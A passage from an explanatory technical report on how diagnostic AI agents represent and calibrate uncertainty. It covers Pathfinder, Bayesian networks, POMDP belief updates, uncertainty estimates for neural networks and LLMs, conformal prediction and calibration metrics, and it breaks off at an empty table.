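Heckerman and the project's expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, first tried to draw the whole network at once and failed (*Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, Heckerman, 1991). Heckerman then had Nathwani compare two similar diseases at a time and draw a small network of the findings that distinguish them. Software merged these into the full network, and the whole process took about 40 hours. For each finding, Nathwani also grouped the diseases that make it equally likely, so that one probability could serve the whole group. This cut the probabilities he had to supply from 75,000 to 14,000. Still, he could rarely reproduce an estimate to more than one significant figure.

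Heckerman used 53 cases that community pathologists had referred to Nathwani to test whether the effort was worthwhile. A less specialised pathologist entered the findings into two versions of Pathfinder, an older one that treated findings as independent given the disease and a newer one that included their dependencies. Nathwani rated how well each set of probabilities matched his own beliefs, without knowing which version had produced it. The older version averaged 7.99 out of 10 and the newer one 8.94, a difference that would rarely arise by chance ($p = 0.007$).

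However, Nathwani had supplied the probabilities for both versions, so the ratings measure how faithfully the network reproduces one expert's judgement. Heckerman did not use the true diagnosis as the standard because, in a separate study, the non-specialist's mistakes in reading the slides were large enough to hide any difference between the versions. An agent that extracts findings from a conversation could have the same problem, since an accurate network cannot correct a symptom that the agent misunderstood.

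### False confidence from dependent findings

An example from the older Pathfinder shows how assuming that findings are independent can cause errors. Necrotizing lymphadenitis, an inflammation that kills lymph-node tissue, has two subtypes. One always shows dead tissue and sometimes has many plasma cells, a type of immune cell. The other may show no dead tissue but never has many plasma cells. A sample with many plasma cells and no dead tissue therefore rules out both subtypes. If the network merges the subtypes and treats the findings as independent, it wrongly keeps the disease as a candidate because each finding is possible on its own.

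Independence can also inflate a correct suspicion. A finding's likelihood ratio is its probability in patients with the disease divided by its probability in patients without it. Multiplying the odds of disease by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the patient has two findings that each have a likelihood ratio of 5. If they are independent given the disease status, the odds become

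$$\frac{1}{9} \times 5 \times 5 = \frac{25}{9},$$

which is a probability of 74%. But if the second finding only repeats the first, it adds nothing. The odds stay at 5 to 9, and the probability is 36%. In general, the second ratio should be

$$\frac{P(f_2 \mid D, f_1)}{P(f_2 \mid \text{no } D, f_1)},$$

the strength of the second finding $f_2$ once the agent already knows the first, $f_1$. If that is 2, the answer is 53%.

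Hospital records contain many such repeats. The same shadow on a lung may appear in the radiology report, the ward notes and the discharge letter, and an agent that counted it three times would calculate a probability of 93%. Errors this large can change a decision. In the earlier example of a patient with a suspected clot after surgery, the threshold for giving anti-clotting drugs was a 50% probability of a clot. An agent that counted one finding twice would calculate 74% and give the drugs, when the correct probability was 36%.

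Assuming independence matters less when the aim is only to rank diseases. A user who wants a list of likely diseases may hardly notice if the top one has a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.80. In his memoir *Heckerthoughts* (2023), Heckerman recalls that the first Pathfinder relied on an independence assumption he knew to be false, yet worked so well that he and two colleagues started a company to build more such systems.

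### Adding decisions and time

An influence diagram extends a Bayesian network with nodes for decisions and for how good or bad each outcome is. Arrows into a decision show what information the agent will have when it decides. In the small network, a decision node might have two options, anti-clotting drugs or no drugs, with arrows from breathlessness and fever. A loss node would depend on the decision and on whether the patient has an embolism. As before, the agent chooses the option with the lower expected loss. To let the agent order a leg scan first, the designer adds a second decision, with an arrow from the scan's result to the treatment decision.

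In Pathfinder's influence diagram, the decision is which diagnosis to make, and every pairing of a true disease with a diagnosis has a value. With about 60 diseases, this would have required 3,600 values. Nathwani cut the number to 1,296 by grouping diseases with the same treatment and prognosis. Breaking the values into parts removed most of the remaining work, but the task still took about 60 hours. Heckerman measured every harm as the risk of immediate death that a person would accept to avoid it. Two weeks of needless antibiotics might equal a 5 in a million risk of death. Missing Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, is far worse because the chance of a cure falls from 90% to under 20% by the time the patient returns.

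Diseases also change while the agent gathers information. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model of sequential choice in which the true state, here the disease and its stage, is hidden. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, the belief $b$ changes to

$$b'(d') = \frac{Z(o \mid d', a) \sum_d T(d' \mid d, a)\, b(d)}{\sum_{d''} Z(o \mid d'', a) \sum_d T(d'' \mid d, a)\, b(d)}.$$

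$T$ is the probability that state $d$ turns into $d'$, and $Z$ is the probability of the observation in the new state. The agent first predicts how the patient may have changed and then applies Bayes' rule. If the disease stays the same, as in the small network, the agent needs only the second step.

Suppose an infection has a 20% chance of being severe, and 30% of mild infections become severe overnight without treatment. By morning, before any test, the probability that an untreated infection is severe is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 44\%$. A blood test is positive in 80% of severe infections and 20% of mild ones. A positive result raises the probability to 76%, and a negative result lowers it to 16%. An agent that ignored the possible overnight change would get 50% and 6% instead. If it treated only when the probability was above 10%, it would wrongly withhold treatment after a negative result.

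If the model is right, the agent needs to remember only its belief about the patient's present state. The past affects future test results and outcomes only through that state, and the belief already includes everything the past reveals about it. If the agent has the same belief about two patients, it should choose the same next action for both, even if their histories differ. This works only if the state includes everything that matters, such as allergies, drugs already given, the stage of the disease and causes of error shared between tests. For example, if a substance in the patient's blood falsely raises a test result, repeating the test will give the same false reading. An agent that remembers only its belief about the disease would count the second result as new evidence, so the state must also record whether the substance is present.

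### When the true disease is missing

A network can only divide its probability among the diseases it contains. Suppose it lists only $A$ and $B$, equally likely at first, and the findings have a probability of 0.001 under $A$ and 0.00001 under $B$. The network reports $A$ at 99%, although both diseases explain the findings very badly. Adding a rare disease $C$, with a prior of 1% and a probability of 0.3 for the findings, changes the result to 86% for $C$ and 14% for $A$. More findings would not have helped the original network, because they push $A$ closer to certainty as long as $A$ fits them slightly better than $B$ on average.

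*A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013) notes that the system assumes every patient has one of its listed diseases, which exposes it to this error. QMR-DT is somewhat safer because it allows all its diseases to be absent at once, and the leak can account for findings that those diseases don't explain. A designer can also add an "other disease" category, though its probabilities are hard to estimate. Another option is to monitor the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the total probability of the findings. A low value, such as the figure of about 1 in 2,000 in the example, suggests that something is missing from the model. But any long list of findings has a low probability, so the agent would have to compare the value with what is normal for lists of that length.

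### Giving a language model an explicit belief

An LLM agent usually works from a growing transcript, and it may act differently if the same medical content is worded differently. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) proposes keeping the belief outside the LLM. An engine updates the belief with the POMDP formula and gives the LLM only the resulting probabilities, not the history. The paper proves that the LLM then acts as a policy on beliefs, but does not prove that the policy is good.

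The engine was tested on Tiger, a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and correctly identifies the safe door 85% of the time. Opening a door after one reading loses an average of 6.5 points. Two readings that agree raise the probability of choosing the safe door to 97% and the expected gain to 6.7 points, so a good agent gathers more evidence before opening a door.

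| Agent using GPT-4o | Safe door opened | Average extra listens | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 32 of 40 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Belief written in words | 32 of 40 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Belief-State Engine | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 0.234 |

The Brier score is the squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. A constant 50:50 guess scores 0.5, so the LLM that described its belief in words did no better than guessing on this measure. It also opened a door immediately every time.

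The result is promising but weak. The confidence intervals for the average points overlap, and in a separate run of 25 games the same engine opened the safe door only 21 times (84%). On a larger task, in which the agent attacks a simulated computer network with 64 possible states, the engine did not clearly score more points, and its Brier score was worse than that of the belief in words (0.908 against 0.779). The abstract describes six baselines, ten ablations (versions with one part removed or changed) and a repeat on an open model, but Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge later in the paper that they ran only two baselines, three ablations and no repeat. Neither task was medical, and in both the engine had the correct probabilities from the start.

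A hospital would also need to know whether the LLM's decisions are consistent with its beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a way to check this by comparing LLMs' stated probabilities with their diagnostic choices. Its four tasks include heart disease, diabetes and two expert-built networks for fever and crying in children.

### Can a language model build the network?

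In medicine, someone has to build the network first, and LLMs might replace much of the expert labour that Pathfinder required. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to propose the arrows, with or without patient data. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) uses LLMs to estimate the probabilities once the arrows are known. Combining these estimates with data gave more accurate probabilities than data alone. One simple way to combine them is to treat the LLM's estimate as a number of imaginary patients. Suppose the LLM's estimate is that 40% of patients with an embolism have a swollen leg, and the designer counts this as 10 patients. If 4 of 5 real patients with an embolism have a swollen leg, the combined estimate is $(4 + 4)/(10 + 5) = 53\%$, instead of the 80% from real patients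 alone. The LLM's estimate matters less as real patients accumulate.

*ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for an agent that interviews patients. An LLM collects symptoms and risk factors from a small set of clinical notes, draws arrows that a medical reference page supports, and estimates the probabilities. During the interview, an LLM marks each symptom as confirmed or denied, the network updates the probability of each disease, and the LLM chooses the next question. For a patient who had coughed for three weeks and recently brought up blood, the network gave tuberculosis a probability of 89%, and bronchitis and pneumonia 5% each. In tests with simulated patients, based on synthetic profiles and real hospital notes, the system ranked the correct diagnosis higher than LLMs did, either alone or with a document search. The gains were largest for small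 models, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

Two of the shortcuts could produce false confidence, so the 89% may be unreliable even though the rankings improved. To keep the calculation fast, Saley and colleagues assume that only one disease is present. In the small network, their formula would put embolism at 8.5% after breathlessness and fever instead of 20%, which is below a 10% action threshold, simply because pneumonia is the better single explanation. They also set every leak to 0.001. If the reference page for one disease omits headache and the page for another leads the LLM to estimate it at 30%, a headache unrelated to either disease multiplies the odds in favor of the second by about 300. The language model can overrule the network when the network's probabilities seem to conflict with the conversation. This may catch some of these errors, but the action then no longer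 follows from the calculated probabilities.

In *Proactive Knowledge Inquiry in Doctor-Patient Dialogue*, Pan, Liu and You (2026) use a looser form of belief tracking to choose questions and recommendations. In ten scripted consultations, their system identified 48 of 60 important risks (80%), compared with 70% for fixed question templates. They describe the system's belief as an approximation, not a fully calibrated probability, so it may help decide what to ask next but is not ready to be compared with a treatment threshold.

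## How can a neural network or language model estimate its own uncertainty?

A designer can inspect every probability in a Bayesian network. A neural network instead learns up to billions of numerical weights from past cases, and its last step turns a score into a probability. When there are two possible answers, the formula is usually

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $z$ is the log-odds of disease. Suppose a network has learned $z = 2(x - 3)$ from patients whose blood marker $x$ was between 1 and 5. It gives a probability of 50% at a reading of 3 and 98% at a reading of 5. At 10, it gives 99.9999%, although no patient in the training data had a reading near 10. The new patient may have a different disease, or the laboratory may use different units. The formula takes no account of this, because the output depends only on how far the patient lies from the boundary between the two answers,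 and not on how many similar patients the network learned from.

Training does not correct the problem because it rewards accurate probabilities only for the patients in the data and does not constrain the rest of the curve. With more than two labels, networks use a version of the formula called softmax, which divides 100% among the labels. A classifier whose only labels are pneumonia and healthy lungs would likewise have to split 100% between them, even for an X-ray of a knee. *Uncertainty aware training to improve deep learning model calibration* (Dawood, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that softmax tends to give overconfident predictions on familiar as well as unfamiliar data.

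### Dropout, ensembles and distance

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Designers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The agent runs the same patient's data through the network perhaps 50 times, with different units switched off each time. It uses the mean of the outputs as the predicted probability and their spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

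Suppose two units contribute to the log-odds. For patient A they contribute +1 each, and for patient B they contribute +5 and −3. Both totals are 2, so the full network gives each patient a probability of 88%. Dropout removes each unit half the time and doubles the contribution of any unit it keeps, which leaves the average total unchanged.

| Units kept | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 98% | 98% |
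| Only the first | 88% | 99.995% |
| Only the second | 88% | 0.2% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| Mean | 81% | 62% |

The wide spread for patient B is a sign of conflict between units that could not be seen from the single figure of 88%. The method needs only one trained network, but it multiplies the computation for each patient by the number of runs. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the designer chooses. A conflict between units does not necessarily mean that the network lacks data, since it may have learned from many patients with the same mixed findings.

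A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights and train separately. Training pushes them toward similar answers for common kinds of patient, but ideally they will differ on other patients. An ensemble of ten takes about ten times as much computation to train and run as one network. The main risk is that the networks all learn nearly the same function. They will then extrapolate in the same way, so their agreement about an unfamiliar patient will be little evidence that they are right.

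A distance-aware model directly measures how far a patient is from the training data. One example is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Its hidden layers convert the patient's findings into a list of numbers, and a limit on how much each layer can stretch its input helps preserve distances between patients. The output layer gives more weight to training patients who are closer to the new patient. In a simplified version with a single training patient at distance $d$, the weight is $k = e^{-d^2/2}$. The model moves its log-odds away from the base rate by $k$ times the shift it learned from that patient, and the variance of its estimate is $1 - k^2$. A base rate of 7% and a shift of 3 give these results:

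| Distance from the training patient | Predicted risk | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 1 | 32% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 7% | 1.00 |

Far from the data, the prediction returns to the base rate. This is less overconfident than 99.9999%, but it isn't safe on its own. With an action threshold of 10%, an agent that used only the probability would leave the unfamiliar patient untreated, so it has to use the variance too. A real SNGP approximates this calculation for thousands of patients with one network and one run. Its distances depend on the quality of its inputs, so if nothing in the record shows that a patient is pregnant, the model may place her among ordinary adults.

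### Splitting the total

When several models give probabilities for the same patient, a common formula divides their uncertainty into two parts. Entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and 0 for certainty. For $M$ models with probabilities $p_m$ and mean $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}.$$

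The epistemic part is whatever remains after subtracting the models' average entropy from the entropy of their average.

| Three models' probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Researchers dispute whether these numbers really measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The formula counts everything the models agree on as aleatoric, even if they agree because they share a blind spot. For example, the three models that give 0.9 may never have learned from a similar patient. Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* that disagreement within an ensemble is partly a measure of noise in the data. When a predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, large changes in the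 log-odds hardly affect the training loss, so training does little to bring the networks to the same value. They approximate the variance of the log-odds as proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 25 times as large at a risk of 1% as at 50%.

Some of that extra variance seems legitimate, because rare events are harder to estimate on the log-odds scale. If 1 of 100 similar patients died, one more death would double the estimated risk, but if 50 had died, one more would hardly change it. Still, an agent that escalated the patients with the highest variance would send clinicians many of the patients whose predicted risk is lowest.

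### A test on men with prostate cancer

Blattmann and colleagues compared three methods on 7,664 men with prostate cancer from an American cancer screening trial. Each method used 34 features, such as tumour stage and earlier illnesses, to predict whether a man would die of the cancer within 13 years of diagnosis, as 536 (7%) did. The first method was an ensemble of 500 networks, and the second was a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight. Both have priors that the paper calls implicit, because their starting assumptions about weights only indirectly determine how predictions behave away from the training data. The third was an SNGP, whose prior explicitly makes uncertainty grow with distance from the training data.

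The methods were almost identical by the usual measures in cross-validation. The AUC was 0.863 for the Bayesian network and the SNGP and 0.857 for the ensemble, and all three had an ECE of 0.011. But when Blattmann and colleagues ranked the men by epistemic uncertainty, only the SNGP's predictions were worse for the men with higher uncertainty, as they should be. The ensemble's and the Bayesian network's predictions were better for those with higher uncertainty. An agent that used either of these two methods' uncertainty scores to decide which cases to escalate would have done worse than one that escalated at random.

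To find out why, they made an artificial dataset in which the probability of a positive label varied along one feature and the number of training examples varied along the other. They then tested the methods on examples spread evenly across both features. Where there were few training examples, the SNGP's uncertainty rose and its predictions moved towards 50%. The other two methods' uncertainty mostly followed the noise in the labels.

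This was the study's only test on data distributed differently from the training set, and it involved no patients. Training on men from one hospital system and testing on men from another would be more convincing. Blattmann and colleagues say that their results do not settle which method is best, since they tried only one clinical task and a few designs. But they do show that a model with an ECE close to zero can still make individual predictions that lack support, which ECE does not identify. They suggest that clinicians concentrate on cases with high epistemic uncertainty, because reviewing a truly ambiguous case rarely helps. An ambiguous case may still be worth pursuing if an agent can order another test. Hauke and colleagues used chest X-rays to study whether an uncertainty warning changes what an agent does.

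### Signals from a language model

An LLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. An agent can get a confidence score from it in several ways:

- **Stated confidence:** the agent asks the LLM for a number from 0 to 100. This is cheap and works with any model.
- **Token probability:** the agent reads the probability of the tokens in the answer. This costs almost nothing extra, but some companies do not release these numbers.
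- **Agreement:** the agent asks the same question several times and counts how often the most common answer appears. Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one.
- **Semantic entropy:** the agent also takes several samples, but groups answers with the same meaning before it calculates their entropy.

Suppose a model's ten sampled answers are "pulmonary embolism" four times, "PE" twice, "blood clot in the lung" once and "pneumonia" three times. Counting each wording separately gives the top answer only 40% and an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the three names for a clot gives that diagnosis 70% and pneumonia 30%, and the entropy falls to 0.88 bits, which reflects uncertainty about the disease rather than its name.

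Another language model usually does the grouping by checking whether each answer implies the other. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) applies this to lists of possible diagnoses and merges two labels if each implies the other with a probability of at least 0.7. By this rule, "pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" should remain separate, because the second implies the first but the first doesn't imply the second. The framework also divides the entropy by its maximum for that number of groups. An even split between two diseases therefore gets the same score as an even split among ten, although an agent might need only one test to decide between two.

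Averaging token probabilities can overstate an LLM's confidence in a diagnosis, because once it has written the first token of the name, the others may be almost certain. If the first token has a probability of 10% and the next four 95% each, the average is 78%, but multiplying all five gives only an 8% probability of writing the whole name. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan et al., 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity" that scored 0.754 for this reason. Even the product measures only how likely the model is to write those words. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers et al., 2025) distinguishes this from pre-test probability, which is how likely the patient is to have the disease before a test is done.

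### Which signal works best?

Researchers usually compare these signals by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec et al., 2025) tested nine LLMs on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. The models typically stated a confidence of 90 to 100, whether they were right or wrong. Token probability separated correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.87 compared with 0.51 to 0.70. GPT-4o had the highest AUC on both measures. When its token probability was above a cut-off that rounds to 100%, 98% of its answers were correct, compared with 66% below the cut-off.

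Token probabilities suit multiple-choice questions because each answer is a single letter. Ren and colleagues instead asked for diagnoses in free text and compared 27 methods on 583 cases. They also varied how much of each case the model received, from a single exchange to the full record. The table gives the AUC of the method they selected as best for each type. They could not test token probabilities on GPT-4.1.

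| Model and cases | Stated confidence | Token probability | Agreement between samples | MedConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, synthetic dialogues | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.722 |
| Llama 3.1, doctor–patient dialogues | 0.636 | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3.1, exam cases | 0.641 | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.796 |
| GPT-4.1, synthetic dialogues | 0.682 | not tested | 0.622 | 0.795 |
| GPT-4.1, doctor–patient dialogues | 0.628 | not tested | 0.593 | 0.672 |
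| GPT-4.1, exam cases | 0.642 | not tested | 0.667 | 0.690 |

Stated confidence was the best of the standard signals in dialogues but the worst in exam cases. No signal was reliably best, so a hospital would have to compare them on its own kind of case. Stated confidence was also unstable, varying about three times as much as token probability when Ren and colleagues added a paraphrase of something the patient had already mentioned.

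The paper's own method, MedConf, looks up the symptoms expected for the proposed diagnosis, marks each one as supported, missing or contradicted by the patient's account, and asks the LLM for a confidence score based on that list. In one example, a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever gets a diagnosis of appendicitis with a confidence of only 30, because several decisive findings are missing. In the paper's table, MedConf's AUC is on average 0.052 higher than that of the best standard signal. However, the paper gives MedConf's AUC for Llama 3.1 on synthetic dialogues as 0.722 in one place and 0.772 in another, a discrepancy almost as large as the average improvement.

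Ren and colleagues also used each signal to decide when an agent should stop questioning a simulated patient. With token probability, the agent stopped after an average of 5 utterances and got 24% of diagnoses right. With stated confidence, it stopped after 25 and got 36% right, and with MedConf it reached the same accuracy after 18. All three accuracies are low, and a higher threshold for token probability might have narrowed the gap.

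Semantic entropy does well on short factual questions. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), its AUC on a set of biomedical questions is 0.842, compared with 0.790 for asking the model whether its own answer is true and 0.678 for an entropy that ignores shared meanings. A version that only counts the answers with each meaning scores 0.840. It needs no token probabilities, so it can be used on closed models, as *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* does in radiology. But unlike most factual questions, a patient's first complaint usually leaves out information needed for an answer.

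### Why repeated answers can agree on an error

Agreement between samples measures how concentrated a model's answers are, not how often they are right. If a model gives the same wrong diagnosis 95% of the time, five samples will all agree on it in 77% of trials ($0.95^5$). Taking a hundred samples would only estimate the 95% more accurately. Ren and colleagues describe a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model trained mostly on flu cases may answer "flu" every time.

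When all of a model's sampled answers have the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero and cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. *Semantic Energy* (2025) examines such questions in two general-knowledge sets. Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were correct for only about 56% of these questions in one set and 75% in the other. A score based on the model's raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities, raised the AUC for separating right from wrong answers from 0.50 to 0.67 and 0.62, respectively. *Multi-Modal Explainable Medical AI Assistant for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) proposes a similar fix for medical images, using the probability of the unanimous answer. Both methods need access to the model's internals, and neither can detect an error that the model makes with high probability.

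Rewording the question does not solve the problem either. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option for 77 of 200 exam questions under all five prompt styles. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that confidence based on agreement was also too high for larger models (o1 and models from the Gemini and DeepSeek families).

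Zhang and colleagues had much better results with agreement between runs. Their agent repeated the whole work-up each time, so the runs could differ in the evidence gathered as well as in the final answer. Agreement between such runs may be more informative than agreement between a model's repeated readings of the same text.

### Recognising that a note is incomplete

An LLM can also learn to detect missing evidence directly. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a set of models called ConfiDx to decide whether a clinical note meets the official criteria for a diagnosis. They started with 24,367 notes from a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. They masked some of the required evidence in half of the notes, and experts checked that the most likely diagnosis stayed the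 same. They then trained four open 70-billion-parameter models to give the diagnosis, explain it, flag incomplete notes and explain what was missing.

The ConfiDx models flagged between 59% and 66% of the incomplete test notes, while the best of the original models flagged under 6%. On average, the ConfiDx models flagged 47% of the incomplete notes for six diseases absent from the training data and 50% of those from a hospital system in Minnesota. ConfiDx therefore learned something about missing evidence that applies beyond its training data, but it still overlooked about half the incomplete notes in unfamiliar settings.

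The best scores imply that about a quarter of the notes ConfiDx flagged as incomplete were false alarms, in a test where half the notes were incomplete. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey in which 13.6% of American primary care visits had missing clinical information. If ConfiDx had the same error rates at those visits, only about a third of its flags would be correct. Masked notes are also tidier than real ones, where findings may be vague or contradictory as well as missing.

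Zhou and colleagues compared ConfiDx with commercial models on 35 published case reports. On 20 of these, the commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, correctly judged whether the evidence was sufficient in 45% to 65% of cases, even though they received the true diagnosis and its criteria. ConfiDx scored between 80% and 90% across the reports. This is weak evidence about today's commercial systems because there were few cases and newer models have since replaced those tested.

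On 200 notes about the six unfamiliar diseases, expert clinicians alone did better than ConfiDx alone on all four tasks. In one group, the experts made a diagnosis, ConfiDx received it and gave its own output, and the experts then reconsidered. Their recognition of incomplete notes improved by 10.7% and their explanations of what was missing by 26.3%. Their diagnoses did not improve substantially, although ConfiDx disagreed with 28 of their 38 wrong diagnoses and only 14 of their 162 correct ones. The experts were therefore wrong in two thirds of the cases where ConfiDx disagreed with them and 6% of the cases where it agreed.

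A ConfiDx flag indicates that evidence for a diagnosis is missing, which doesn't mean the diagnosis is probably wrong. The masked notes still pointed to the correct disease, so an agent could be right about the diagnosis and also right to flag it. The explanation may be more valuable than the flag, since the agent can use it to choose which finding to ask about next. However, ConfiDx's explanations of missing evidence matched the reference only 21% to 25% of the time on the main test notes, so the agent would often ask about the wrong finding.

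### Conformal prediction

None of these signals has a guaranteed error rate. Split conformal prediction adds one by using data from patients left out of training. It produces a set of diagnoses that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency.

Suppose a hospital wants the set to include the true disease for 80% of patients, and it has nine calibration patients with known diagnoses. The model gave their true diseases probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each patient's error score is one minus that probability:

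$$0.05,\; 0.10,\; 0.15,\; 0.20,\; 0.30,\; 0.40,\; 0.55,\; 0.70,\; 0.90.$$

For $n$ calibration patients and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the method takes the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The eighth score is 0.70, so the set for a new patient includes every disease with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives appendicitis 0.50, an inflamed gallbladder 0.35 and two other diseases 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains appendicitis and the inflamed gallbladder. If no disease reaches 0.30, the set is empty, which is a good reason to escalate.

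The proof uses only the ranks of the error scores. Suppose the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, so that any order of the ten is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new patient's error score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. The set contains the true disease exactly when this score is no higher than the eighth-lowest calibration score, which means it is among the eight lowest of the ten. The probability of this is $8/10$. This doesn't depend on the quality of the model, so even a bad model's sets contain the true disease 80% of the time, but they will usually be too large to be useful.

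Nine patients are too few for 95% coverage. The threshold would be the tenth of nine scores, which does not exist, so the set would have to include every disease. The hospital would need at least 19 patients. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration groups, so a given system's coverage can be above or below 80%. The standard deviation of that coverage is 12 percentage points with nine patients and about 1 point with 999.

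Sets that meet a coverage target on average can still be less reliable for some patients than for others. Suppose a system with 90% coverage serves 900 ordinary adults and 100 pregnant women. It can reach that target if its sets include the true disease for 94% of the ordinary adults but only 54% of the pregnant women. If the hospital then opens a maternity unit and half its patients are pregnant, coverage falls to 74%, even though the model and the diseases have not changed. The hospital could calibrate separately for pregnant women, but it would need data from enough of them, and there will always be smaller groups that it has not considered.

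An agent also should not rule out a disease just because it is missing from the set. The example's cut-off of 0.30 would exclude a heart attack that has a 10% probability, even when the threshold for ordering heart tests is 1%. The method limits how often the set omits the true disease, but it treats every omission as equally bad.

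## How is calibration measured, and can reinforcement learning improve it?

An action threshold is useful only if the agent's probabilities are accurate, and conformal prediction does not make them accurate. Checking their accuracy requires many patients with known diagnoses, because a single case cannot show whether a confidence of 0.7 was justified. Suppose an agent diagnosed ten patients, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.5, and follow-up revealed the true diagnoses.

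| Confidence | Diagnosis | Patients | Squared error for each | Log loss for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Right | 4 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | Wrong | 1 | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| 0.5 | Right | 3 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | Wrong | 2 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

The agent was right in 80% of the cases at 0.9 and 60% of those at 0.5, so the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times |0.8 - 0.9| + 0.5 \times |0.6 - 0.5| = 0.10.$$

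The Brier score is the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, with a right diagnosis counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Here it is $(4 \times 0.01 + 0.81 + 5 \times 0.25)/10 = 0.21$. (The scores for the Tiger puzzle added the errors for both doors, which doubles the figure.) Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, and it averages 0.619. The single wrong diagnosis at 0.9 accounts for more than a third of the total log loss. At a confidence of 0.999, its log loss would have been 6.9, while a squared error can never exceed 1, so log loss penalizes mistakes made with near certainty much more heavily.

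A reliability curve plots accuracy against confidence, and a perfectly calibrated agent's curve follows the diagonal. This agent was 60% accurate at a confidence of 0.5, which is above the diagonal, and 80% accurate at 0.9, which is below it. The line between these two points is flatter than the diagonal because the agent is underconfident at 0.5 and overconfident at 0.9. Ten patients are far too few to trust such a curve, since one more error at 0.9 would lower that point from 80% to 60%.

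### What ECE hides

Real confidence scores take many values, so evaluators sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. Wide bins can hide miscalibration. If one bin held all ten patients, the average confidence would be 0.70 and the accuracy 70%, so the ECE would be zero. Very narrow bins can make a well-calibrated agent look miscalibrated. In a bin with one patient, a well-calibrated confidence of 0.7 produces a gap of 0.3 when the agent is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, or 0.42 on average. A comparison of two agents' ECEs therefore means little unless both used the same bins and a similar number of patients.

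Errors can also cancel across groups of patients. Suppose an agent reports 0.7 confidence in its diagnoses for 100 younger and 100 older patients, and is right about 90 of the younger patients and 50 of the older ones. It is right 70% of the time overall, so its ECE is zero, but the ECE within each group is 0.20. If the agent gave a risky drug whenever its confidence was above 60%, it would give the drug to older patients whose diagnoses are as likely to be wrong as right. Calculating ECE separately for each group would reveal the problem, as long as each group is large enough to keep gaps due to chance small.

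As defined here, ECE checks only the leading diagnosis. In the earlier chest-pain example, an agent could have an ECE of zero for acid reflux and still assign a 0.5% probability to a heart attack in patients whose true risk is 10%. A hospital that uses action thresholds also has to check the probabilities of the dangerous diseases.

An agent can even achieve perfect calibration by reporting the same confidence for every patient. If it is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7, its ECE is zero. The table compares this agent with the original one and with a corrected version that reports 0.8 and 0.6 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. The AUC counts a tie in confidence between a right and a wrong diagnosis as half.

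| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
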